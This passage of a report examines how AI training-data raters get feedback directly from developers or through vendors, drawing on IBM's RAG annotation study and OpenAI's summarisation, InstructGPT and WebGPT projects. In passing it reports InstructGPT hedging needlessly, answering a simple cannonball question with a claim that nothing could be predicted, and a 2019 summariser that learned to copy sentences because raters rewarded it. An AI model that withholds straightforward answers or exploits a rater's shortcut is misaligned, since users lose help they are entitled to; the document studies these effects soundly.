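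Promoting workers to graders did not save money either. Each final question cost $1.75 without intervention, $4.23 with expert grading, including the experts' time, and $5 with promoted graders. Experts spent about half an hour per worker on each round. At that rate, one round for Mercor's 30,000 workers would take about 15,000 hours of expert time.

Only workers who were kept after each cut received the message, so it is impossible to tell how much of the result came from feedback. The harder questions were also no better for training a model, although the datasets were small. A developer collecting preference data would have to check separately whether better-looking ratings lead to a better reward model.

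Workers may be more useful for ranking one another than for teaching one another. *Crowd Guilds* (Whiting, Gamage et al., 2016) recruited 300 Mechanical Turk workers for a two-week experiment in which they anonymously reviewed samples of one another's work. In one group, workers saw the reviews they received, which determined their level, and higher levels came with higher recommended pay. The other group also wrote reviews, but workers never saw the ones they received. When reviews had consequences, scores were lower on average (2.5 out of 4 instead of 3.0) and correlated more strongly with workers' true accuracy (0.36 instead of 0.18).

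The effect on the work itself was uncertain (p = 0.07), and workers who found the feedback more useful were not more accurate. Comments became shorter and blunter. One worker complained that reviewers were "overly judgmental in order to show that they deserve to be in Level 2". Vendors that promote raters to review others may have the same problem, since a reviewer who finds few faults can seem not to be doing the job.

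Better selection does little about guideline errors, because the careful raters who remain still misread the rule.

### No vendor in the experiments

These experiments compared feedback with no feedback, or one source with another. None sent workers the same message both directly and through an intermediary, so they don't measure the effect of direct contact. They give more support to feedback that explains a specific mistake, comes from someone who knows the right answer, and arrives while the worker is still doing similar tasks. The evidence for prompt feedback is indirect, because no experiment varied the delay while keeping the message the same.

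The feedback that worked involved little personal contact. In Mamykina and colleagues' study, workers saw the dietitian's answers and comments beside their own, and in Ho and Yin's, workers read a stored explanation. A vendor could have displayed the same text. These results give no reason to expect raters to learn less from a developer's explanation when a vendor passes it on promptly and in full.

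But vendors may change the feedback before it reaches raters. Suppose the developer's staff write, "B was better, because A missed the wrong company name", and the rater receives only a weekly agreement score of 74%. The closest evidence for this case is the flower experiment, in which workers learned nothing from a percentage score. If a supervisor writes a new explanation instead, that may not be reliable either. The graders whom Nangia and colleagues promoted had all done well when experts graded their work, but this didn't make them reliable judges of other people's work.

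Direct contact could matter more when the feedback is wrong. The dietitian in the nutrition experiment was the authority on the meals, but a developer correcting a lawyer may not be the authority on the law, and the lawyer should dispute a mistaken correction. Workers in the Shepherd and nutrition experiments could not reply to the expert, so these studies don't show how much a vendor would interfere with such a dispute.

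An open channel doesn't guarantee good communication either. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi, 2021) states that good communication between requesters and workers can improve data, but doesn't test this. It does report workers' ratings of how well 19 Mechanical Turk requesters communicated, and five were rated poor even though no vendor stood between them and the workers. The IBM study by Rosenthal and colleagues comes closer to comparing direct with vendor-mediated feedback. IBM's own annotators got immediate personal replies, while feedback for a vendor's annotators went in batches to an intermediary, who decided how to pass it on.

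## A year-long comparison of direct and vendor-mediated feedback

From May 2024 to May 2025, Rosenthal and colleagues gave the same task to two groups of professional raters but could talk directly to only one. The seven internal raters worked for IBM, as the researchers did, and could reach them by email, Slack or video call. The 40 external raters came from a vendor, apparently Defined.AI, which is named in the paper's acknowledgements. The vendor's representative, who met the researchers once a week, relayed all instructions, questions and feedback.

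The study wasn't a controlled experiment. Nobody assigned raters to the groups at random, and the groups also differed in pay, experience and size.

### What the raters had to write

The raters wrote conversations with a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Such a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question, and a language model writes an answer based on them. At each turn, the rater asked a question, checked the passages the system had found, searched for better ones if necessary, and corrected the answer to match them. The documents came from Wikipedia, a financial advice forum, US government websites and a cloud provider's technical manuals (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025, *MTRAG*).

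IBM wanted conversations that were difficult for the chatbot. It considered a question too easy if the chatbot's first answer needed no correction, and it wanted each question to draw on new passages. The researchers therefore counted how many answers the rater had edited and how many different relevant passages the conversation used. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that these counts are only rough measures of quality, because a conversation can score well on them and still be poor.

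### From the pilot to the main task

Both groups misunderstood the task in the same way. Their pilot conversations were too easy, with only one or two edited answers each and about one new passage per question. The researchers rewrote the training slides to explain how difficult the questions should be and added examples of how to improve a weak conversation. They also changed the software to show raters hints when a conversation had a problem, such as too few different passages, and a checklist before they submitted the conversation.

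External raters received the new instructions through the vendor. Internal raters went over them with the researchers in video meetings and then did a second small pilot, with some of the feedback in real time.

| Average | Internal, pilot | Internal, main task | External, pilot | External, main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of conversations | 53 | 127 | 33 | 491 |
| Turns per conversation | 3.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
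| Edited answers per conversation | 1.5 | 7.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Different passages per conversation | 4.0 | 17.1 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Edited answers per turn (derived) | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Different passages per turn (derived) | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The derived rows divide the averages per conversation by the average number of turns. They give a fairer comparison than the totals, because the internal conversations in the main task were almost twice as long. Katsis and colleagues report that the instructions for those conversations specified six to nine turns.

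The share of answers that the external raters edited rose by 44 percentage points, compared with 52 for the internal raters, so the vendor seems to have conveyed that answers should need correcting. The external raters made less progress on the other requirement. Both groups started at about 1.1 different passages per turn, but the internal group gained almost 1.2 and the external group only 0.6.

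Some of the external group's improvement may come from selection. The table includes only the 491 of 800 external conversations that the vendor's checkers accepted, whereas the internal figures cover everything the internal group wrote. The gap between the groups was probably wider before that check.

The length of the conversations may have widened the gap in edited answers. Katsis and colleagues found that the best search method returned 89% of the relevant passages for opening questions but only 47% for later ones. Opening answers are therefore less likely to need editing, and they make up a larger share of a short conversation. Both groups also received the new instructions and the new software features together, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated.

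The number of searches is less informative. In the main task, internal raters made 12.7 searches per conversation and external raters made 6.2, or about 1.7 and 1.5 per turn. The pilot figure of 1.0 for both groups can't be on the same scale, because the definition counts every question as a search and the pilot conversations had about four questions each.

### Two rounds of rejections

After the vendor's check, IBM's internal raters reviewed conversations from both groups. They accepted 110 of 127 internal conversations (87%) and 173 of 251 external ones (69%). If those 251 were typical of the conversations the vendor had approved, about 42 of every 100 conversations by external raters would have passed both checks.

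The vendor had rejected 39% of the conversations, and IBM's reviewers still rejected nearly a third of the rest. A vendor's checkers can enforce only the parts of the guidelines they understand. *Quality Assured* (2024) reports similarly weak results from checks in image labelling, even when the checkers had detailed instructions. Internal checks made no difference to median accuracy at two of four annotation companies and improved it by less than 2% at the other two. Giving the original annotators better instructions, with pictures, helped much more.

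Direct contact did not make checking unnecessary either. In the internal conversations, reviewers corrected 31% of the answers, according to Katsis and colleagues.

The 18-point gap in acceptance is hard to interpret because the reviewers belonged to the internal group and, as Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge, may have preferred their own group's work. However, the reviewers gave specific reasons for rejecting external conversations. For example, one had no edited answers, and in another the documents did not answer three of the four questions.

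The researchers also note that 74% of the rejected external conversations had at least one automatic comment, which the software adds for faults such as too few passages or edits, but so did 60% of the accepted ones. If these percentages apply to all 251 conversations, the reviewers rejected about 36% of those with an automatic comment and 23% of those without. The automatic checks therefore account for only a small part of the reviewers' decisions. The rest could reflect faults that software can't detect, or a preference for colleagues' work.

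Reviewers also accepted 72% of conversations that a language model wrote by itself, slightly more than the 69% they accepted from the external raters. Those conversations used about 0.8 different passages per turn, less than half the external raters' figure. Acceptance and variety of passages evidently measure different things, so it is more informative that the external raters did worse than the internal ones on both.

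### Working time, the order of steps and on-screen hints

In February 2025, the researchers surveyed all seven internal raters and 24 of the 40 external ones. Internal raters took an average of 60 to 75 minutes to write a conversation, and external raters took 30 to 45. Rosenthal and colleagues believe vendor-mediated feedback made external raters work faster and less carefully.

However, the internal raters' conversations were longer. Dividing these times by the average conversation lengths in the main task gives roughly eight to ten minutes per turn for internal raters and seven to eleven for external raters. There is no sign that external raters rushed their turns. They reported reading fewer passages per turn, which is consistent with the narrower range of passages in their conversations.

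The survey also asked raters to put the steps of a turn in order. The correct order is to write the question, sort out the passages, and then edit the answer, because the answer has to match the passages. All seven internal raters gave this order, as did 14 of the 19 external raters who had written more than 50 conversations. Three of the ten most prolific, with 100 conversations or more, got it wrong, so practice alone had not corrected them. Some of those who gave the wrong order considered themselves proficient in RAG.

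With only seven people in one group, this isn't strong evidence of a difference. If each internal rater had the same 74% chance of being right as those 19 external raters, all seven would be right about one time in eight.

The groups disagreed most about the on-screen hints. The survey asked how much the quality of a rater's conversations would fall if IBM removed each of eight software features, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Internal raters gave the hints an average of 4.29 and external raters 2.88. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even in so small a survey. *RAGAPHENE* (Fadnis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), which describes the software, reports only a single average of 3.19 for 31 raters, so it does not show the difference between the groups.

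Rosenthal and colleagues present the hints as a substitute for feedback that they couldn't give directly. The ratings don't support this for external raters, who most needed a substitute but put the hints second from last. They didn't object to automatic reminders in general, since they gave the checklist 3.71, close to the internal raters' 3.87.

A hint about passages may be more useful to someone who has discussed with the researchers why variety matters. By the time of the survey, the internal raters had also reviewed other people's conversations for the same faults, and that alone could have persuaded them that the hints were important.

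### Guideline errors that persisted

The most direct evidence about guideline errors is an observation in Rosenthal and colleagues' discussion of their tutorials. Early in the project, many of the problems in external raters' finished conversations were ones that internal raters had raised with the researchers directly. Some concerned how to use the software for particular steps, such as making sure the passages varied across a whole conversation.

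Internal raters could ask questions when they were confused, and the researchers learned from those questions which instructions to improve. When external raters were confused, the researchers found out from the finished work and might then have to discard it.

The researchers also never received a comment from external raters about the quality of the tutorials, although raters could send questions through the vendor's representative. The finished conversations suggested that the tutorials were unclear. Without that evidence, the researchers could easily have taken the lack of comments as a sign that the tutorials were clear. The external raters did have opinions about the work, and some added written comments when the survey asked about particular software features.

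The instructions or the software were probably at fault, not the external raters, since both groups had the same trouble. Comparing external raters only with one another might not have exposed this. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that annotators can agree because they all follow ambiguous instructions in the same way. IBM had a second group that could say what was unclear, but a developer whose only raters come through a vendor might see the same poor work and ask for better raters.

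This evidence is suggestive but limited. Rosenthal and colleagues don't count the recurring problems or report how long each one lasted, and they could recognise only problems visible in the conversations. The per-turn figures give some independent support, because the external group fell furthest behind on variety of passages, one of the problems internal raters had reported.

The same pattern may occur elsewhere. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), an interview study, also reports that information goes missing when work passes between clients, checkers and annotation teams.

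But vendors don't always have this effect. *SAM 3* (2025), which presents a model for finding and outlining objects in images, describes a research team that also met its vendor weekly. The team used a spreadsheet to answer the vendor's questions about unclear cases, kept a chat thread open with the vendor, and often added new cases to the guidelines. The vendor's checkers then gave feedback to individual annotators, and the team reports fewer repeated errors.

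The size of the benefit is unknown because there was no comparison group, but questions about the guidelines clearly reached the people who could change them. IBM also met its vendor weekly, so weekly meetings alone are not enough. The written record of questions and rulings may explain the difference.

### Other explanations for the gap

IBM paid its internal raters by the hour, while external raters earned money only for accepted conversations. Rosenthal and colleagues warn that this difference may have affected quality, and earlier research gives reasons to expect effects in both directions. Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay*, found that financial incentives can be used to trade quality for speed. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that paying per task risks rushed work, although a vendor that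 pays by the hour may set quotas that have much the same effect.

Paying only for accepted work also gives raters a reason to do it well. In a proofreading experiment described in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), workers who could earn a bonus for good performance found 1.3 more typos on average than workers who weren't offered one (p = 0.042). Payment per conversation most obviously rewards writing short conversations. The external raters did write short ones, but they didn't spend noticeably less time on each turn.

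The internal raters were also more experienced. Five of the seven had worked as annotators for at least five years, while 16 of the 24 external raters in the survey had done so for less than three.

In the pilot, the two groups produced similar work, even though they already differed in experience and presumably in pay. If experience alone made the internal raters better, they should have been well ahead from the start. Something after the pilot seems to have caused the gap, and the extra meetings and real-time feedback are obvious candidates.

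That doesn't rule out pay and experience, because both could matter more as the task becomes harder. Experienced raters may learn faster from the same instructions, and raters paid by the hour earn more when a conversation takes more work, unlike those paid a fixed amount.

The difference in group size also complicates the comparison. Researchers can talk individually to seven people far more easily than to 40, so the internal raters probably received more attention as well as more direct attention. If IBM had put all 40 external raters on Slack, its replies might have been slower and less personal. The same difficulty arises with *MENLO* (2025), a preference-data project covering 47 languages, where the vendor's raters also had less contact, with one live question session a week compared with two or three for the expert raters.

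Finally, IBM's raters wrote conversations instead of choosing between two outputs. Harvey and colleagues class writing as production and choosing as evaluation, two different kinds of annotation. The two overlap somewhat here, because each edited answer leaves a pair of outputs, the chatbot's original and the version the rater considered better. IBM Research's *A benchmark for evaluating conversational RAG* also describes a plan to use the conversations to train a future version of the company's Granite models.

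Still, a preference comparison usually takes less time and explanation than writing a whole conversation, so a vendor may have fewer chances to garble the instructions. But the errors that do get through may be harder to notice. IBM's researchers could see from a conversation that every answer relied on the same three passages, while a choice between two outputs, with no explanation, doesn't provide that kind of evidence.

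### Using both groups

Rosenthal and colleagues recommend using both groups. A small internal group tries the guidelines first and reports what is unclear, and the developer then fixes them for everyone. At IBM, the researchers used internal raters' comments to improve the external raters' guidelines and video tutorials, which had to be more thorough because those raters couldn't ask questions directly.

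External raters can then do narrower tasks, such as writing an opening question like "What time does the park close?" that should make the chatbot ask for clarification. Internal raters write the rest of the conversation. When external raters write whole conversations, internal raters review and edit them.

Over the year, external raters wrote about 5,000 conversations and internal raters about 1,500. External raters wrote more in total because there were more of them, but internal raters wrote more per person (about 214 conversations, compared with about 125).

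The arrangement also saves internal raters' time, though perhaps less than the time per conversation suggests. They took 30 to 45 minutes to review a conversation, and 69% of external conversations were accepted, so each accepted one took 43 to 65 minutes of internal time. An accepted internal conversation took 103 to 138 minutes, because one internal rater had to write it and another had to review it. But internal conversations were nearly twice as long, so the saving per turn was only about a fifth, or more if short conversations are quicker to review.

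Review also can do little about the external group's main weakness, the narrow range of passages its conversations drew on. Reviewers could correct answers and change which passages counted as relevant, but they couldn't rewrite questions or add passages, because that would have disrupted the rest of the conversation. The average number of passages marked as relevant in external conversations fell during review, from 10.1 to 8.4. Raters have to know that they should draw on a wide range of passages before they start writing, so repairing the guidelines matters more than review. Rosenthal and colleagues did not measure how much the external raters' work improved after those repairs.

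IBM seems to have relied on the internal group for its published benchmarks. The first contained only conversations that internal raters had written and reviewed, and Rosenthal and colleagues suggest using the other accepted conversations as training data. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up benchmark, consists of 666 tasks taken from conversations by "a small set of human annotators". Its acknowledgements list the same eight people as the year-long study but no vendor.

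Internal raters can also miss gaps in the guidelines. For example, all seven had the order of steps right, so they had no reason to report that it needed explaining. IBM learned only by asking that several external raters had it wrong, and by then some had written more than 100 conversations.

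## Direct contact and agreement in published preference-data projects

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI published detailed accounts of how it found, trained and checked its raters. The models are now obsolete, but two of the projects come close to a before-and-after comparison for preference data. IBM's year-long study could not provide one because its raters wrote conversations instead of giving preferences. In both OpenAI projects, raters compared summaries of Reddit posts, and Scale AI supplied at least some of the raters. In the first project, Scale also trained the raters and checked their work. In the second, OpenAI's researchers trained the raters, checked their work and talked to them directly.

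### Instructions sent through Scale AI in 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 on four tasks: continuing a passage of fiction in a happy tone, continuing one with vivid physical detail, summarising Reddit posts, and summarising news articles. Raters compared four outputs at a time and picked the best.

The researchers sent Scale written instructions and about 100 example comparisons with their own judgments. Scale taught the task to a few trusted raters, then used their answers to test the freelancers who did most of the work. The instructions for Reddit posts were a few lines long and didn't discourage copying. According to them, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the post.

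After training on 60,000 comparisons, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Copying made its summaries accurate; when the researchers checked 30 from each source, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries had no unsupported statements, compared with six from each source before the training. Raters preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries.

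Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters strongly preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The first would be an error in the guidelines, since the instructions penalised only making things up and copying is the easiest way to avoid that. But this doesn't explain why the preference was so strong, so they suspected that some raters were simply checking whether the summary's words appeared in the original, which is quick. Both explanations could be true, since raters in a hurry had a reason to take this shortcut and the instructions didn't rule it out.

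A rater could have exposed the gap by asking whether it was all right for a summary to be just the opening of the post, but Ziegler and colleagues don't describe any way for raters to ask them that. They say they missed the problem because they were collecting judgements while the model trained, which made quality control harder.

### Training raters directly in 2020

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried to close the gap between what researchers wanted and what raters rewarded. They first compared many summaries themselves. Then they hired a few raters, discussed disagreements with them, and wrote instructions for a larger group.

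During paid training, new raters saw which summary the researchers had chosen, and why, immediately after some comparisons. They stayed on if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. During the main job, raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and occasionally discuss disagreements with a researcher by video call. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, which let the researchers find disagreements and show them to the people involved. On the project's website, raters could also explain a decision or object to a question.

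The new instructions listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. The researchers gave no fixed rule for weighing these qualities against one another, telling raters this was "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website".

Raters came from Upwork, Scale and another labelling company, Lionbridge. Scale recruited raters for both projects, but the projects differed in who talked to the raters and who checked their work.

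Raters also seem to have judged copied text by a different standard in 2020, at least on Reddit posts. In 2019, the first three sentences of a post had beaten a human-written summary 97% of the time, but in 2020 simple methods of extracting sentences did poorly. Stiennon and colleagues had also removed many of the weaker human summaries, which made the rest harder to beat and may partly explain the difference. Less copying by the 2020 models would be weaker evidence that raters had changed, because those models had learned from human-written summaries before reinforcement learning began. In the 2019 project, the same starting point had reduced copying to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news.

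On news articles, raters still preferred the first three sentences to human-written summaries. To check whether this was a mistake, the researchers examined a sample of 143 judgements. In 20 of them, raters had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. Thirteen of those 20 human-written summaries left out a key point, often because their writers had assumed that readers could see the headline. Ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers also found that the raters' explanations made sense. Some of the 2019 raters' enthusiasm for copied news text was probably reasonable too.

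### Agreement on a common scale

Both projects measured developer-rater agreement, but the raw percentages aren't comparable. Two people choosing at random agree 25% of the time when there are four options and 50% when there are two. Researchers also disagree with one another, so perfect agreement isn't a realistic target. One way to allow for both is to ask how far raters got from chance towards the level at which researchers agree among themselves:

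share = (researcher-rater agreement − chance) / (researcher-researcher agreement − chance)

| Task | Chance | Researcher and rater | Two researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations, 2019 | 25% | 44% | 62% | 51% |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | 25% | 38% | 61% | 36% |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 50% | 77% | 73% | 117% |

The 2019 paper's main text gives researcher-rater agreement as 38% for happy continuations and 46% for summaries, but a table in its appendix lists those figures as agreement between pairs of raters and gives 44% and 38% for a researcher and a rater. The table is more likely to be right because its margins of error are smaller for pairs of raters (±2 points) than for the other pairs (±5), as expected when five raters but only two researchers judged each item.

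On summaries, the 2019 raters agreed with one another more often (46%) than with the researchers (38%). On happy continuations, they agreed with one another less often (38%) than with the researchers (44%). The difference on summaries is small enough to be chance, but it would also be expected if the raters shared a standard that the researchers did not, such as checking for copied words.

A share above 100% can occur when raters judge more carefully than a busy researcher, because they can then match each researcher more often than the researchers match one another. It may also be noise, because the 77% has a standard error of 2 points and the 73% has one of 4. Combining errors of this size gives a standard error of about 22 points for the 2020 share and about 15 for each of the 2019 shares. The improvement on summaries is too large to dismiss as chance, but the figures are too imprecise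 to conclude that the raters were better than the researchers.

The 77% also covers only comparisons between summaries from a single model, and it leaves out cases where either person was indifferent. Across the comparisons used to train the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues estimate that raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time, which would give a share of 100% if researchers agreed with each other equally often on that wider set. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, about 80% on the easiest, and about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons together. Measured against 95%, the raters' 77% would be a share of 60%. The raters had come to match the researchers' quick individual judgements, but they may still have been far from matching what the researchers would have decided after discussion.

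### What else changed between the projects

Direct contact was only one of several differences.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Raters judged outputs while the model trained | Researchers sent large batches between rounds of training |
| Deadline | Very fast turnaround | Much less pressure |
| Choice | Best of four | Better of two, on a nine-point confidence scale |
| Selection | Scale filtered out freelancers | Researchers kept raters partly for agreeing with them |
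| Agreement measured on | 100 items per task from the initial model | Pairs from one supervised model, without indifferent answers |

Timing and deadlines could account for much of the improvement. In the 2019 system, by the time Scale identified a poor rater, some of that person's judgements might already have gone into the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues blamed poor data quality for their results and said that collecting data during training had lowered that quality further. They planned to work in batches instead, and didn't mention talking to raters. Stiennon and colleagues adopted batches and direct contact at the same time and credited both for the improvement.

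Rater selection is a more awkward problem because it raises researcher-rater agreement without affecting agreement between researchers. If half the raters match the researchers 65% of the time and the other half 81%, firing the weaker half raises the average from 73% to 81%.

The number of options probably matters less. If each person either recognises the best output or guesses evenly among all the options, the share is the same with two options as with four. Real raters can often rule out one bad output and then hesitate between the others, so the adjustment is only approximate. Leaving out indifferent answers should raise both kinds of agreement, so it may also have a limited effect on the share.

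Because so much changed at once, one comparison between projects can't isolate the effect of a chat room or a video call. It does show that raters recruited partly through vendors can judge summaries much as a developer's researchers do. Reaching that agreement took thousands of hours of raters' time and, according to Stiennon and colleagues, significant researcher time.

When Stiennon and colleagues excluded judgements from raters who agreed with them less often, the reward model did not become more accurate. The extra data seem to have been worth more than the closer agreement. This is consistent with random rater error, which largely averages out. They also found, consistent with this, that taking the most common answer from three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

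### InstructGPT and WebGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used much the same approach for InstructGPT. Their raters passed a screening test that partly measured agreement with the researchers, with a flexible cut-off of 75%. The researchers then trained the raters, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a chat room. They kept the team to about 40 people partly to make communication easier.

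These raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group through the same suppliers to see whether people who hadn't produced any training data would like the model. This held-out group took no screening test, but its members agreed 77.3% of the time.

Both figures measure agreement among raters, not agreement with the researchers, so they don't show that careful selection and close contact achieve nothing. The 2019 summaries suggest that raters can agree with one another about the wrong thing. Ouyang and colleagues describe the groups as differing in screening, not in how much they heard from researchers, and the two groups may not have judged equally difficult outputs. The comparison is still a reason not to treat agreement among raters as proof that a project's screening or chat room worked.

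Contact didn't prevent guideline errors either. In an anonymous survey, all 19 respondents agreed that the instructions made clear what to do. Those instructions told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, which Ouyang and colleagues suspect is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. The raters may have understood the instruction perfectly. They can use a chat room to clear up a confusing rule, but they may never think to ask about a clear rule that has a bad side effect.

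*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a less conversational arrangement, which OpenAI used to train a model to search the web and answer questions with references. Ten freelancers from Upwork supplied about 25% of the human data, and 46 people from the vendor Surge AI supplied about 75%. Researchers gave them a video and a detailed instruction document, then checked their work by hand during a paid trial of a few hours. For the comparisons, the researchers also completed about 100 tasks themselves and had every rater do the same ones.

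Researchers and raters agreed 74% of the time, and raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. Both figures combine the Upwork and Surge AI raters, so they don't show whether the vendor's raters did better or worse. The 74% isn't directly comparable with the 77% from 2020, because Nakano and colleagues counted a neutral answer against a non-neutral one as half an agreement instead of leaving it out. If a fifth of comparisons were half agreements, agreement on the rest would have been 80%. Nakano and colleagues give no figure for agreement between researchers, so it isn't possible to calculate a share.

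The paper describes a more structured task, in which raters marked whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge, instead of researching whether the answer was true. They then rated the answers on several points before making an overall choice. Each comparison took about ten minutes. The paper doesn't describe a chat room or office hours, and a vendor could pass these instructions to raters with little loss of detail.

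Nakano and colleagues also surveyed their raters three times and asked, among other things, whether they had found any shortcuts for working faster. If OpenAI had asked the 2019 raters this, some might have admitted to checking for copied sentences. Even without a conversation, a survey lets the developer ask about problems that raters wouldn't think to report.

WebGPT therefore weakens the argument that high agreement requires constant personal contact, but not the argument for giving raters explanations and checking their work against researchers' own judgements. Live contact seems most useful when the guidelines are still incomplete, as they were for the 2020 summaries, and raters have to learn from feedback how to weigh qualities against each other.

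### Do raters learn to echo the developer?

These figures have a more basic weakness as evidence of quality. If researchers show raters the preferred answer, explain it, answer their questions and fire those who keep disagreeing, agreement will rise whether or not the researchers are right. Higher agreement may only mean that the raters have learned to predict the researchers' answers.

The researchers acknowledged the role of their own preferences. Stiennon and colleagues defined their goal as summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning their model to their own preferences as well as the raters', because the researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. Using agreement both to select raters and to judge the outcome makes the objection stronger.

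There is some evidence that the raters used their own judgment. In the news comparisons, raters trained to agree with the researchers repeatedly made a choice that surprised the researchers, and their written reasons persuaded the researchers to accept it. Contact with the raters thus showed the researchers faults in the human-written summaries that they would have missed if the raters had only repeated the researchers' views.

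InstructGPT's held-out raters preferred its outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, at about the same rate as the original raters did. Ouyang and colleagues also split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted raters' choices 72.4% of the time within those four groups and 69.6% of the time in the fifth. The raters' choices were therefore not very idiosyncratic. But all five groups shared the same instructions and chat room, so the test can't detect an assumption that every group had picked up from the researchers.

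Nakano and colleagues worried that their detailed criteria might not match what real users wanted, so for one evaluation they hired new raters who had never seen those criteria and gave them only minimal instructions. These raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the most popular answers on Reddit 69% of the time. This shows that people without the researchers' training also liked the model's answers, but it doesn't measure how often the new and experienced raters would have made the same individual choices.

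Raters who are independent of the developer don't necessarily judge carefully, either. The 2019 raters had much less contact with the researchers, and some may have used that freedom to look for copied words rather than form a considered opinion.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this problem is widespread. They divide raters' responses into four types. In the first, raters have no real opinion and answer because the task requires it. In the second, they construct a preference on the spot, and it may change with the wording of the question or the order of the options. The third reflects a fault in the measurement, for example when raters understand the question differently. Only the fourth expresses a genuine preference, which should stay fairly stable when the question is repeated or reworded.

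In Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis of two existing datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's view of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and changed average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of raters would change some close votes, so 18.6% isn't the share of prompts that inconsistent raters got wrong. Still, the change is large enough that developers shouldn't assume every rating reflects a settled opinion.

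Contact affects the four types differently. When a rater has no opinion, an explanation from the developer doesn't override anything valuable. When a rater is forming an opinion during the task, the explanation may determine that opinion. When raters understand the question differently, clarifying it can improve the data without telling anyone what to answer.

The job application letter from the beginning shows why the last case is easy to miss. Suppose one rater takes "helpful" to mean encouraging and another takes it to mean useful. The first picks the output that praises the letter, while the second picks the one that points out the wrong company name. Each would make the same choice again next week, so a consistency test would find nothing wrong. The developer has to ask them what they thought "helpful" meant.

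Consistent choices don't rule out echoing either, because a rater who has memorised the developer's rule will apply it every time and look like someone with a firm preference. Developers who want to know how much their training changed a rater's choices could record those choices before giving any feedback and compare them with choices on similar pairs afterwards.

### When agreement with the developer counts as quality

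Whether echoing researchers is a fault depends on what the raters are meant to do. Coyne places all three of OpenAI's projects from 2019, 2020 and 2022 under the extension model, in which raters answer as the designers would if they had time. For that purpose, agreement with researchers is the right measure, and contact that increases it is an improvement. The objection to echoing then applies only if the result is described as what people in general prefer.

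It has much more force under the evidence and authority models. If raters know something that the developer doesn't, or have some standing to decide, pressure to agree with the developer removes the reason for asking them. Coyne's recommendations for different kinds of question lead to different uses of agreement and contact:

| Question for the rater | Whose judgement should count | Does agreement with the developer show quality? | Suitable contact |
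|---|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Mainly the developer's | Yes | Explain the preferred answer |
| Is this dose of a medicine correct? | People who know the facts | Only if the developer's answer is correct | Discuss sources and let raters dispute the answer |
| Is it offensive to repeat this song lyric? | The community's | No | Explain the question, not the answer |
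| Should the model take a position on a political controversy? | A representative group's | No | Explain the question, not the answer |

The second row is the hardest to apply, because low agreement can mean either that a rater doesn't know the subject or that the developer's reference labels are wrong. For expert work, agreement is useful mainly for finding cases that need another look.

Community Alignment, the dataset presented in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, belongs with the last two rows. Its raters could ask about the task but gave their own opinions, so training that increased their agreement with the researchers would have damaged the data. Ghafouri and colleagues would still want the researchers to check whether those opinions are stable and whether everyone understood the question the same way.

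It can be hard to explain a question without suggesting the answer. In its 2022 project, Anthropic mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which Coyne classes as the evidence model. It also ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases. Coyne argues that the channel diluted the raters' judgement with the researchers' own, but concedes that it may have been necessary to run the project. Raters who ask what "harmful" covers will usually want an example, and any example with a verdict gives them a hint about how to judge the next case.

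Researchers can also mix the purposes without noticing. Ouyang and colleagues selected raters partly because the raters felt able to recognise speech that different cultural groups would find sensitive, which is a reason to listen to them when they disagree. But the same selection process favoured people who agreed with the researchers about which speech was sensitive, so a candidate who recognised an insult that the researchers had missed would have scored worse.

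Coyne proposes separating the questions. A rater could judge an answer's tone in one task and whether it is offensive in another, and the developer would correct only the tone judgments. The developer would have to decide in advance which disagreements it wants to remove, and whoever supervises the raters, including a vendor, would have to know which task allows corrections.

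## Where questions and corrections get lost at a vendor

Suppose a rater is comparing two answers about the job application letter, under guidelines that call for warmth. She can't tell whether the warmer answer should win even though it doesn't catch the wrong company name in the letter. On OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, she could have asked a researcher in the shared chat room. At a vendor, she would normally ask her team lead, who might ask a manager, who might ask the developer, and any answer would come back by the same route.

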